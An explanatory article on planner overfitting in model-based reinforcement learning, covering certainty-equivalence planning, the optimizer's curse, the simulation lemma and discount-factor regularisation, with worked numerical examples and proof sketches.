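# Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning: Planning on Models Estimated from Sparse or Noisy Data

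## Planning with a model learned from data

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or game-playing program makes a series of decisions and collects numerical rewards along the way. A model-based agent first uses recorded experience to estimate how its environment responds to each action, then computes the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that would earn the most reward if the estimate were right. With sparse or noisy data, the estimate contains errors, and the policy that scores best on it tends to get part of its score from those errors. Planner overfitting means choosing a policy that scores well on the estimated model partly because of these errors and does worse in the true environment. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) used the name in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for a problem that Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had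 analysed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition model T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
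- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses weight for every step of delay.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect when it starts there and follows the policy:

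V_π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). This bound is also roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still count, which is about 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

We will use a small made-up example throughout. A machine is either working or broken, and nobody repairs it. While it works, the operator can run it gently, which earns a reward of 0.5 per step with no risk, or run it hard, which earns 1 per step but has a 20% chance of breaking it at the end of each step. A broken machine earns nothing. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Running the machine gently forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Running it hard until it breaks is worth v, where v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v, which gives about 3.57.

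An optimal policy has the highest value in every state at once, and at least one such policy always exists. Its value function V⋆ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V⋆(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the working machine, gentle running gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, while one step of hard running followed by gentle running gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. Gentle running is therefore better, and its value matches the 5 used in the calculation, so the equation holds.

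In this literature, planning means solving that equation when T and R are given. One standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Chen and colleagues show that each pass shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so 44 passes bring it below 1% of its initial size when γ is 0.9. For problems with few states, the optimisation is therefore fast and, for practical purposes, exact. The difficulty is that the agent usually has to estimate T.

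### Estimating the transition model by counting

When states and actions are few, the natural estimate is a ratio of counts:

T̂(s, a, s′) = count(s, a, s′) / count(s, a)

The denominator is the number of times the data show action a in state s, and the numerator is how many of those times s′ came next. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the transition model that makes the observed data most probable. The estimated reward R̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards recorded for that pair. If the machine's log contains ten steps of hard running, one of which ended in a breakdown, the estimated chance of a breakdown is 0.1, half the true figure. Such a log is not unusual, since ten steps of hard running produce at most one breakdown about 38% of the time.

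The formula is undefined for a state-action pair that never occurs in the data, because it divides zero by zero. Planning still requires values for that pair, so someone has to choose them. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave every unseen pair a reward of 0.5, the middle of the range, and made all next states equally likely. A designer could instead add imaginary observations to every count (a prior), treat unseen pairs as bad so that the planner avoids them, or treat them as good so that an exploring agent tries them. Each choice is an assumption about a part of the environment that the data don't cover, and the optimal policy can depend heavily on it.

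Even in a small problem, the data can include very few observations of each state-action pair. The test problems of Jiang and colleagues had only 10 states and 2 actions, hence 20 state-action pairs, each of which could lead to 5 different states. Their smallest data sets held 5 trajectories of 10 steps, or 50 observed transitions. That is an average of 2.5 transitions per pair from which to estimate five probabilities.

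When states are continuous, such as a robot's position and speed, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't estimate transition probabilities by counting. Instead, it fits a function, often a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the generic method in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The agent runs a base policy to collect transitions, fits the predictor by minimising its squared error on them, and plans with the fitted model. They add that this works for well-behaved systems if the data cover the states and actions well enough.

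### Certainty-equivalence planning

The simplest way to use an estimated model is certainty-equivalence planning, which computes the model's optimal policy as if the model were exact. In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) describe the resulting policy as the behaviour the agent would compute if it were certain that the estimate matched the truth.

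The method has an estimation step, which computes T̂ and R̂ from the data, and an optimisation step, which solves the Bellman equation with T̂ and R̂ in place of T and R. The optimisation step uses only these estimates, not the counts behind them, so it treats a probability of 0.5 based on two observations exactly like one based on two thousand. Remedies for planner overfitting can change either step. A prior changes the estimates, a shorter planning horizon changes the optimisation, and pessimistic methods pass some information about the counts to the optimisation step so that estimates based on few observations have less influence.

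Certainty equivalence is nevertheless a respectable method. As the data grow, T̂ approaches T. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that the value of a policy built on a wrong model can be bounded in terms of the model's inaccuracy, and concludes that certainty equivalence makes nearly the best possible use of samples in problems with finitely many states. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues review the sharper results. An earlier lower bound by Azar and colleagues says that, on some problems, any method needs on the order of

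|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, times a logarithmic factor, to estimate the optimal values of all state-action pairs to within ε. Certainty equivalence comes close to that limit over part of the range of ε and of the permitted failure probability.

These guarantees do not rule out planner overfitting. They concern the worst case, so another method may do much better on ordinary problems. They also assume the same number of samples for every state-action pair, and they require a lot of data. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the expression comes to 20 million samples, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. The largest data sets that Jiang and colleagues used on problems of that size had 500 transitions.

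### Two discount factors, and rollout length

So far, the same γ has defined how good a policy is and appeared in the Bellman equation that produced the policy. The discount factors for these two uses don't have to be equal.

The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is fixed by the task. The planning discount factor, γ_plan, which Jiang and colleagues call the guidance discount factor, is a setting of the algorithm. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ_plan). A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its weight when γ_plan is 0.99, but only 0.5% when it is 0.9. People have long lowered γ_plan to save computing time. Lowering it to reduce overfitting is called discount regularisation, a term from *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) calls it a popular choice when data are sparse or noisy.

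Rollout length is a third quantity, easily confused with the planning horizon. Many algorithms simulate sequences of steps in the learned model instead of solving the Bellman equation outright, and the rollout length is the number of steps before the simulation stops. Some tree-search planners set the search depth to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ_plan), but the two can differ greatly. In Dyna-Q, a classic algorithm which Gammelli and colleagues describe, the agent simulates one step at a time from states it has actually visited, then adds the discounted value it currently assigns to the simulated next state. The rollout length is 1, yet with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent still plans about 100 steps ahead, because the stored values estimate the rewards beyond that step. A short rollout limits how many model errors accumulate within one simulation, whereas a low planning discount factor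 limits how much the distant future affects the plan.

### Planning loss

A policy computed on the estimated model with γ_plan still has to perform in the true environment, where γ_eval applies. Let π⋆ be the optimal policy for the true environment and γ_eval, and let π̂ be the policy that the planner computed. Then

planning loss = max over s of [ V(s; π⋆) − V(s; π̂) ]

where both values refer to the true environment and γ_eval. This is the definition of Jiang and colleagues, who take the largest gap over all states in their theory and the average gap over states in their experiments. The estimated model plays no part in the scoring. It matters only through its influence on π̂.

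The machine shows how this works. With the log of ten hard steps and one breakdown, and correct estimates of everything else, the values in the working state are as follows:

| Policy | Value on the estimated model | Value in the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always run gently | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Always run hard | 5.26 | 3.57 |

In this example of planner overfitting, the certainty-equivalence planner chooses to run the machine hard. This policy has a value of 5.26 under the estimated model, but its true value is 3.57. The best available policy has a true value of 5, so the planning loss is 1.43.

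A planning loss can also arise with a perfect model. If the planner uses the true breakdown probability of 0.2 but a planning discount factor of 0.8, hard running scores 2.78 against 2.50 for gentle running, because the planner gives too little weight to the earnings that a breakdown would destroy. The planner again picks hard running, and the loss is again 1.43. Shortening the horizon to reduce overfitting can therefore introduce a loss of its own.

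### Randomness, noisy rewards and too few samples

"Noisy data" can mean several things, and only some of them go away with more data.

The environment itself may be random. The machine breaks down on 20% of hard steps, and more observation will not lower that rate. A correct transition model includes this randomness, and a planner with that model handles it properly by averaging over the outcomes.

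Recorded rewards may be noisy even when the average reward is fixed. Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reward in their data. Averaging reduces this noise predictably, so after four observations of a state-action pair, the estimated reward is typically off by 0.05. Planner overfitting can also occur without reward noise. When Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, planning with the full discount factor still did worse than planning with a lower one.

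The remaining error comes from having too few samples, and it is the main subject here. Uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic. For the machine, an estimate of the breakdown probability from 10 hard steps has a standard error of about 0.13, which is large compared with the true value of 0.2. With 1,000 steps, the standard error would fall to about 0.013. Randomness in the environment increases this error. If each action in a given state always led to the same next state, one observation of each state-action pair would be enough to determine the transition model. The more varied the outcomes, the more observations the model needs before its estimated probabilities are close to the true ones.

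### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the environment while it learns, so each decision also yields new data. In offline learning, it must learn a policy from a fixed data set, usually collected under a different policy, without interacting further with the environment.

Model errors are more harmful offline because no new data will correct them. Suppose an online agent has a supply of these machines and estimates that hard running breaks 10% of them per step. It will run them hard, see them break twice as often as expected, update its counts and switch to gentle running. An agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad, however, may stop trying it and never discover the error, which is why online methods need some deliberate exploration. An offline agent with the same ten-step log has only the one breakdown in ten steps to go on. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement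 Learning* (2025) describes the prediction errors that result from naively applying online methods to such data as "irrecoverable" at states and actions missing from the data set.

Often a planner has to rely on data that have already been collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to improve its treatment policy from existing records. A better policy may depend on treatments that doctors seldom gave or patient conditions that they seldom saw, and the records contain the fewest examples of these. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) points out that a learned policy may select actions that are weakly represented in the data, and that an error in the value of such an action can spread through the Bellman equation. A state that the data cover well can therefore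 get a badly wrong value if it leads to one that they hardly cover.

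## How optimising on an estimated model exploits its errors

In the machine example, the planner chose badly because the log happened to contain too few breakdowns. A log with too many would have done no harm, since gentle running was the right choice anyway. So even if errors in opposite directions cancel out in the estimates, their effects on the planner's choices do not, and this matters more as the planner compares more options.

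### Ten risky actions and one safe one

Suppose an agent must make a single decision. A safe action gives an immediate reward of 0.6. Each of ten risky actions gives a reward of 1 after a one-step delay with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives nothing. The evaluation discount factor is 0.99, so the true expected value of a risky action is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the safe action is better. The agent knows the rewards but not the probabilities, and it has tried each risky action four times.

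Its estimate for each action is the share of successes in those four tries. This estimate is unbiased, so its average over many data sets is the true value, 0.5. In any one data set, however, it can be as low as 0 or as high as 1, and each action has a 31% chance of at least three successes. The planner picks the highest of the ten estimates, which averages about 0.86 over many data sets.

On the estimated model, a risky action has a higher value than the safe one if its estimated probability of success is above 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. Three successes in four tries are enough. In about 98% of data sets, at least one of the ten risky actions achieves that, so the planner takes a risky action. Averaged over data sets, the planner's predicted return is 0.86 but its actual return is 0.50, less than the 0.6 that the safe action always gives.

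The table shows how the choice depends on the best record among the ten actions and on the planning discount factor.

| Best record among the ten | Share of data sets | Choice at 0.99 | Choice at 0.7 | Choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes in 4 tries | 48% | risky | risky | safe |
| 3 successes in 4 tries | 50% | risky | safe | safe |
| 2 or fewer | 2% | safe | safe | safe |

A lower planning discount factor leaves the estimates just as inflated, but it raises the estimated probability of a payoff that a risky action needs to be chosen. At a discount factor of 0.7, that probability must exceed 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so a risky action qualifies only if it paid off in every sample, and the planner takes one about 48% of the time. At 0.5, the planner never takes a risky action, because even a certain payoff of 1 is discounted to 0.5, which is less than 0.6.

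That protection also makes the planner reject good risky actions. Suppose there is only one risky action, and its true probability of success is 0.9. It is worth 0.891, far more than the safe action. With four tries of the action, a planner using a discount factor of 0.99 accepts it in 95% of data sets, and a planner using 0.7 accepts it in 66%. A planner using 0.5 always rejects it and loses 0.291 each time, nearly three times the loss from taking one of the bad risky actions. More data would not help, because at 0.5 the planner would reject the action even if it knew the probability exactly.

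With the full discount factor, more data helps, but slowly. An agent that has tried each of the ten original actions 20 times still takes a risky one in about 76% of data sets. After 100 tries of each, it does so in about 16%.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the overestimation in this example the optimizer's curse. As Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*, people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the truly best one. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, or the decision maker would not have chosen c. The true value of c is at most the true value of b. Therefore

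estimate(c) − true value(c) ≥ estimate(b) − true value(b)

The truly best option does not depend on the data, so the right-hand side averages zero. The disappointment on the left-hand side must therefore average at least zero.

Smith and Winkler also calculated that, for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. In the example above, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, so under these assumptions the highest of ten estimates would average about 0.89. The exact average is slightly lower, at 0.86, partly because an estimated probability cannot exceed 1.

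The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation (2007), with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

Errors that all options share also do less harm, because they raise or lower every estimate together and don't favour any option. In planning, policies share errors when they rely on the same estimated transitions. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies, but two policies that differ in only one state rely mostly on the same transitions. Choosing the best of these 1,024 policies is therefore less risky than choosing the best of 1,024 independent estimates.

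Disappointment can occur without planning loss. If the example had no safe action, the planner would still greatly overestimate the value of its chosen action, but its planning loss would be zero because all ten risky actions are equally good. A loss arises only when inflated estimates lead the planner to choose a worse action than the best one available.

### Overestimated policies in a catalogue company's data

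*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) measured both effects in a Markov decision process built from real data. On each mailing date, a mail-order clothing company had to decide which customers to send a catalogue. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought something, how many items they had bought and how much they had paid for them. The records covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observed transitions, and the researchers treated the model estimated from all of this data as the true one.

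They began with the company's existing mailing policy, which did not depend on the estimates. Even then there can be some bias. The value of a policy π on the estimated model is

V̂_π = (I − γT̂_π)⁻¹ R̂_π

where T̂_π and R̂_π are the estimated transition probabilities and rewards under that policy. The matrix inverse is not a linear function of T̂_π, so unbiased probabilities do not guarantee an unbiased value. But the bias turned out to be tiny. Across 250 subsamples of about 657,000 transitions each, the estimated value averaged $28.65 per customer, against a true value of $28.54.

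Optimising the policy on a subsample made the bias much larger. With 1% of the data, about 1.6 million transitions, the estimated value of the optimised policy exceeded its value on the remaining data by roughly $2, or about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. That sample averaged more than 12,000 transitions per state-action pair, so a large data set does not necessarily remove the bias. Customers' purchases are very noisy, and optimisation could favour an action whose value was overestimated by chance in any of the 64 states.

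The optimised policies were also worse than the true optimum. With 20% of the data and a discount factor of 0.98, the average overestimate was 1.6% of the optimal value and the average shortfall in performance was 0.9%. Mannor and colleagues point out that only the overestimate is easy to correct. Testing the new policy on data not used to choose it gives the company an unbiased forecast of profits but doesn't improve the policy.

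### How small errors grow over a long horizon

In the ten-action example, each wrong probability affects the calculation only once. In a longer task, the same wrong probability can matter at every step. The simulation lemma, a result that goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits the total effect. Suppose that rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state-action pair, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most δ between the estimated model and the true environment. Then, for every policy π,

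|V̂_π − V_π| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

when both values use the same discount factor γ. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can cost, which is at most the entire value of the future. The other reflects how often the error can occur, since about 1/(1 − γ) steps count towards the value. Doubling the planning horizon therefore makes the worst case about four times as bad.

A variant of the machine shows this growth. It earns 1 per step and breaks permanently with probability 0.01 at the end of each step. The estimated model contains no breakdowns, so δ = 0.01.

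| Discount factor | Value on the estimated model | True value | Error | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

An error of one percentage point hardly matters over 10 steps, but it doubles the apparent value over 100. In the last row, the limit is almost ten times the highest value that any policy could have, so it is useless. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out this weakness at large discount factors and prove the best possible limit, which in this notation is γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))). The error in the machine's estimated value equals this limit in every row.

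Because of these errors, the planner may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most twice the largest value error of any policy, if the same discount factor applies throughout.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the tight version of the lemma into a limit on the horizon. Its authors consider pairs of policies that the estimated model ranks in the wrong order, and call a reversal larger than ε if each side prefers its own favourite by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

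H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

If the designer can accept reversals of up to ε = 1, the horizon can be 11 steps when δ is 0.01, but only about 4 when δ is 0.1. A rougher, more conservative rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

These limits describe the worst case, and the overestimate can be much smaller in real problems. In the catalogue data, the overestimate after optimisation was 1.8% of the optimal value at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.4% at 0.996. The optimal value grows with the discount factor, so the 0.4% is a share of a larger value, but the overestimate is still far from growing quadratically.

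### Training and test curves on random problems

Jiang and colleagues drew their test problems, with 10 states and 2 actions each, from a distribution they call Random-MDP. For every state-action pair, a program picks 5 of the 10 states at random as possible next states, draws a number between 0 and 1 for each, and divides each number by their sum to get the transition probabilities. It draws the average reward of each pair uniformly between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor is 0.99.

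Jiang and colleagues built each estimated model by sampling every state-action pair the same number of times (2, 5, 10 or 20). They gave the planner the true rewards, so all errors came from the transition probabilities. They then computed policies with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and scored each policy twice, both times with the evaluation discount factor. The training loss is minus the policy's average value on the estimated model, and the test loss is minus its average value in the true environment.

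In all four cases, the training loss fell steadily as the planning discount factor rose. It has to be lowest at 0.99, because there the planner optimises exactly what the training loss measures. The test loss fell at first, as the planner began to take the future into account, and then rose again while the policy still seemed to be improving when evaluated on the estimated model. With more samples per pair, the test loss was lowest at a higher planning discount factor.

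At a planning discount factor of 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The estimated transitions don't affect that choice, so the policy cannot exploit their errors. Any difference between the two curves at that point comes from the bias that Mannor and colleagues found for policies fixed in advance. As the planning discount factor rises, the policy depends more on the estimated transitions and their errors.

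The curves resemble those of supervised learning, where a more flexible model keeps improving on its training data after it starts to do worse on new data. The differences in value were moderate, with the plots spanning 70 to 82 on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 100. The experiment gave every state-action pair the same number of samples, which recorded data rarely do. However, Jiang and colleagues found the same U-shape in planning loss when they used recorded trajectories.

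### Neural networks and regions without data

Researchers who work with neural-network models usually call this problem model exploitation. A table of counts shows where the agent has never tried an action, but a neural network returns a prediction for any state and action, however far they are from its training data. Predictions far from the data can be badly wrong, and the planner can choose actions that lead to those regions.

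The ten-action example suggests why a planner would tend to do so. A risky action looks better than the safe one in half of all data sets if the agent has tried it once, but in only about 2% if the agent has tried it 100 times. The actions with the least data have the most variable estimates, so they are the most likely to look best by chance. Unlike the errors in this example, a network's errors far from its data need not average out to zero, but a planner that searches widely enough will still find the favourable ones.

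Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, illustrate this with a maze in which a route reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 because the learned model lets the agent pass through a wall. In their experiments, networks trained on 500 transitions predicted 84% to 88% of maze transitions correctly, depending on the size of the maze. In a maze that they examined cell by cell, the errors lay where epistemic uncertainty was high. This average accuracy gives little protection, since a planner looking for the shortest route can be misled by a single false opening in a wall. Many offline methods therefore penalise plans that enter regions the data covers poorly.

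*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes the same weakness in Dreamer and TD-MPC, two families of methods that train policies on trajectories generated by a learned model. The policy may visit regions where data are sparse and the model's predictions are unreliable.

A simulation can also drift away from the training data without the planner causing it. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre is moving. It can predict everything else perfectly, but one wrong prediction produces an image unlike any in the training data. The next prediction starts from that image and contains more errors, and within a few steps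 the targets themselves tend to vanish. This makes the model essentially useless for planning, even though its one-step error is as low as possible.

Another model of the same game made the same mistakes on real images but gave sensible predictions from flawed ones, and it remained useful. One-step accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will support planning. In this game, the drift arose because the model was too simple for its environment, but errors from scarce data can also cause it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends short rollouts from real states as a compromise, because longer ones expose the policy to accumulated errors and model exploitation.

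Exploitation is not noticeable with every learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that could exploit model errors because it adjusts its actions to maximise the return predicted by a learned model. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is evidence against inflated predictions, though it does not prove that the policy is the best available. The authors think that the short prediction horizon probably explains the result, and that replanning after every real step may also have helped. They caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

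## Why searching fewer policies can help

On random problems, a planner's training and test losses look much like those of supervised learning, and Jiang and colleagues argue that they have the same cause. In supervised learning, a program searches a set of candidate rules, the hypothesis class, for the one with the lowest error on the training data. This is called empirical risk minimisation. If the class is large and there is little data, some poor rule is likely to fit the data well by chance. A smaller class makes this less likely, but it may not contain the best rule.

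Certainty-equivalence planning fits this description. The data set consists of n observed transitions for each state-action pair, the candidates are policies, and the planner picks the policy with the highest value on the estimated model. The match isn't perfect because, as Mannor and colleagues found, the estimated value is slightly biased even for a policy fixed in advance. According to Jiang and colleagues, lowering the planning discount factor shrinks the set of candidate policies, which corresponds to the hypothesis class in this analogy.

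### How a low discount factor rules policies out

Suppose the planner is given the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Let Π(γ) be the set of policies that are optimal at planning discount factor γ for at least one possible transition model. A planner that uses γ can only choose a policy in this set, whatever the data. The definition holds the rewards fixed because if they could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor.

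For the machine in the earlier example, the set contains only hard running when γ is below 0.5, and both hard and gentle running when γ is above 0.5. The transition model that most favours gentle running is one in which gentle running never breaks the machine and hard running always does. Under that model, gentle running is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and hard running is worth 1, so gentle running is better only if γ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the planner would choose hard running regardless of the breakdown data. Here the smaller set leaves out the better policy, since gentle running is the right choice at the evaluation discount factor of 0.9.

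Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues makes three claims about Π(γ) in any problem with finitely many states:

- At γ = 0, the set contains exactly one policy, provided that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- As γ rises, policies can join the set but never leave it.
- For some γ below 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, provided that the highest available reward is not the same in every state.

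The claim about γ = 0 is immediate, because a planner that ignores the future has no use for transition probabilities.

To show that policies never leave the set, take a policy that is optimal for a transition model T at discount factor γ. The proof has to find another transition model that makes the same policy optimal at a higher discount factor γ′. It does so by slowing the environment down. At each step, the state stays the same with probability α and otherwise changes according to T:

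T′(s, a, s′) = (1 − α) T(s, a, s′) + α · 1[s′ = s], with α = (1 − γ/γ′) / (1 − γ)

The expression 1[s′ = s] equals 1 if the next state is the current one and 0 otherwise. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 requires α = 8/9, so the next state is drawn from T only once every nine steps on average. Discounting at 0.9 over this random wait gives the next move a weight of exactly 0.5, as in the original problem. The agent also collects the same reward repeatedly while it waits, which multiplies every policy's value by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′), or 5 in this case. This doesn't change the ranking of the policies, so the same policy remains optimal.

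The proof of the lower limit on the set's size uses two states. The first has the action with the highest reward in any state, and in the second even the best action earns less. Any policy that chooses the best immediate action in these two states and arbitrary actions elsewhere is optimal under some transition model, provided future rewards have enough weight. In that model, the policy's action in every state except the second leads to the first state, where the agent can stay forever. Every other action leads to the second state, which the agent can never leave. There are |A|^(|S|−2) such policies because the choice of action is free in all but two states.

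With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. The discount factor need not be very high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that deviates from the policy gains at most 1 immediately and then loses γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the best rewards in the two special states. When that difference is 0.5, the loss exceeds the gain for any γ above 2/3.

### The bound on planning loss

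Theorem 2 turns the size of this set into a guarantee. Suppose that rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, and that the data contain n independent transitions for every state-action pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ_plan) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_plan)) + (2 R_max / (1 − γ_plan)²) × √( L / 2n )

where L = ln( 2 |S| |A| |Π(γ_plan)| / δ ).

The left-hand part, the horizon term, accounts for the loss from looking less far ahead. It equals R_max times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ_plan), which is a worst-case value for the rewards that the planner undervalues. It falls to zero as γ_plan approaches γ_eval. The right-hand part, the estimation term, accounts for the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as the data grow and rises with γ_plan. The sum of the two terms can therefore be lowest at an intermediate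 planning discount factor, and this minimum moves towards γ_eval as n increases.

The number of policies affects the estimation term. The true environment and the estimated model have the same rewards, so the optimal policies of both belong to Π(γ_plan). The earlier limit on the loss therefore becomes twice the largest value error among the policies in that set, rather than among all policies.

The next step bounds the value error using errors in single transitions. For a given policy π and state-action pair, the reward plus the discounted true value of the next state can be averaged over the n sampled next states or over the true probabilities. The policy's value error is at most 1/(1 − γ_plan) times the largest difference between these two averages over all state-action pairs.

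If the policy is fixed in advance, this difference is the gap between an average of n independent numbers and its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded numbers, makes a large gap exponentially unlikely. But the planner chooses its policy after seeing the data, and it may choose one whose average came out too high. The proof therefore requires the averages for all policies in the set to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one average is inaccurate is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is. There are |S| |A| |Π(γ_plan)| averages, so this sum is at most δ if each average fails with probability at most δ divided by that number. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the size of the gap puts the number of averages inside a logarithm.

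For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, γ_plan = 0.9, R_max = 1, 20 samples per state-action pair, δ = 0.05 and 256 policies, the proof bounds the error in each average by 5.5, and therefore the error in each value by 55 and the loss from model error by 111.

### Measuring complexity without counting

Counting policies treats two of them as entirely separate even if they differ in only one unimportant state and have almost the same value everywhere. It also requires known rewards. Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues avoids both problems by using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise.

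To calculate it for one state-action pair, give each of the n recorded samples a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and look for the policy whose predictions match these signs best:

Rademacher complexity = average over random signs of [ max over π of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ( rᵢ + γ V_π(s′ᵢ) ) ]

Here rᵢ and s′ᵢ are the reward and the next state in sample i. If all policies have similar values, adding more of them hardly raises the maximum. The theorem keeps the horizon term and replaces the estimation term with

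(2 / (1 − γ_plan)) × [ 2C + (3 R_max / (1 − γ_plan)) × √( ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) / 2n ) ]

where C is the largest Rademacher complexity of any state-action pair. This version holds when the agent estimates the rewards as well as the transitions.

The Rademacher bound has no counterpart to Theorem 1, because Jiang and colleagues did not prove that Rademacher complexity rises with the planning discount factor. They measured it on 10,000 random problems with 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples per state-action pair, and it rose in all four cases. An agent could not repeat the measurement on a real task, because the formula contains the true values V_π. The bound is also no tighter than Theorem 2 in small problems. In the numerical example above, the square-root term is 258 even if C is zero, more than twice the whole estimation term of Theorem 2.

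### Any restricted set of policies

Nothing in this reasoning is specific to discount factors. Arumugam and colleagues proved a version for any restricted policy class, such as policies that sometimes act at random. Let V be a policy's true value and V̂ its value on the estimated model, both at the evaluation discount factor and averaged over states. Let ρ be the policy in the class with the highest true value, and ρ̂ the one with the highest estimated value, which is the planner's choice. Then

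V(π⋆) − V(ρ̂) ≤ [ V(π⋆) − V(ρ) ] + 2 × max over p in the class of | V(p) − V̂(p) |

The bracket is what the restriction costs even with a perfect model, and the rest is what model errors can add. To prove the inequality, split the difference between the two restricted policies into three parts:

V(ρ) − V(ρ̂) = [ V(ρ) − V̂(ρ) ] + [ V̂(ρ) − V̂(ρ̂) ] + [ V̂(ρ̂) − V(ρ̂) ]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because ρ̂ has the highest estimated value in the class. Each of the other two brackets is the value error of a policy in the class, so it is at most the largest such error. Adding V(π⋆) − V(ρ) to both sides completes the proof.

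Enlarging the policy class never increases the value lost by restricting the search, and it never reduces the largest value error. In the earlier example with ten risky actions, a planning discount factor of 0.5 left only the safe action in the class. This restriction lost no value when the risky actions were bad, but it lost 0.291 when there was one risky action with a 90% chance of success.

Lowering the discount factor restricts the policy class, and it also makes the planner rank the remaining policies by their short-term value. The planner may therefore miss the policy in this smaller class that has the highest value at the evaluation discount factor. The horizon term in Theorem 2 covers this loss too.

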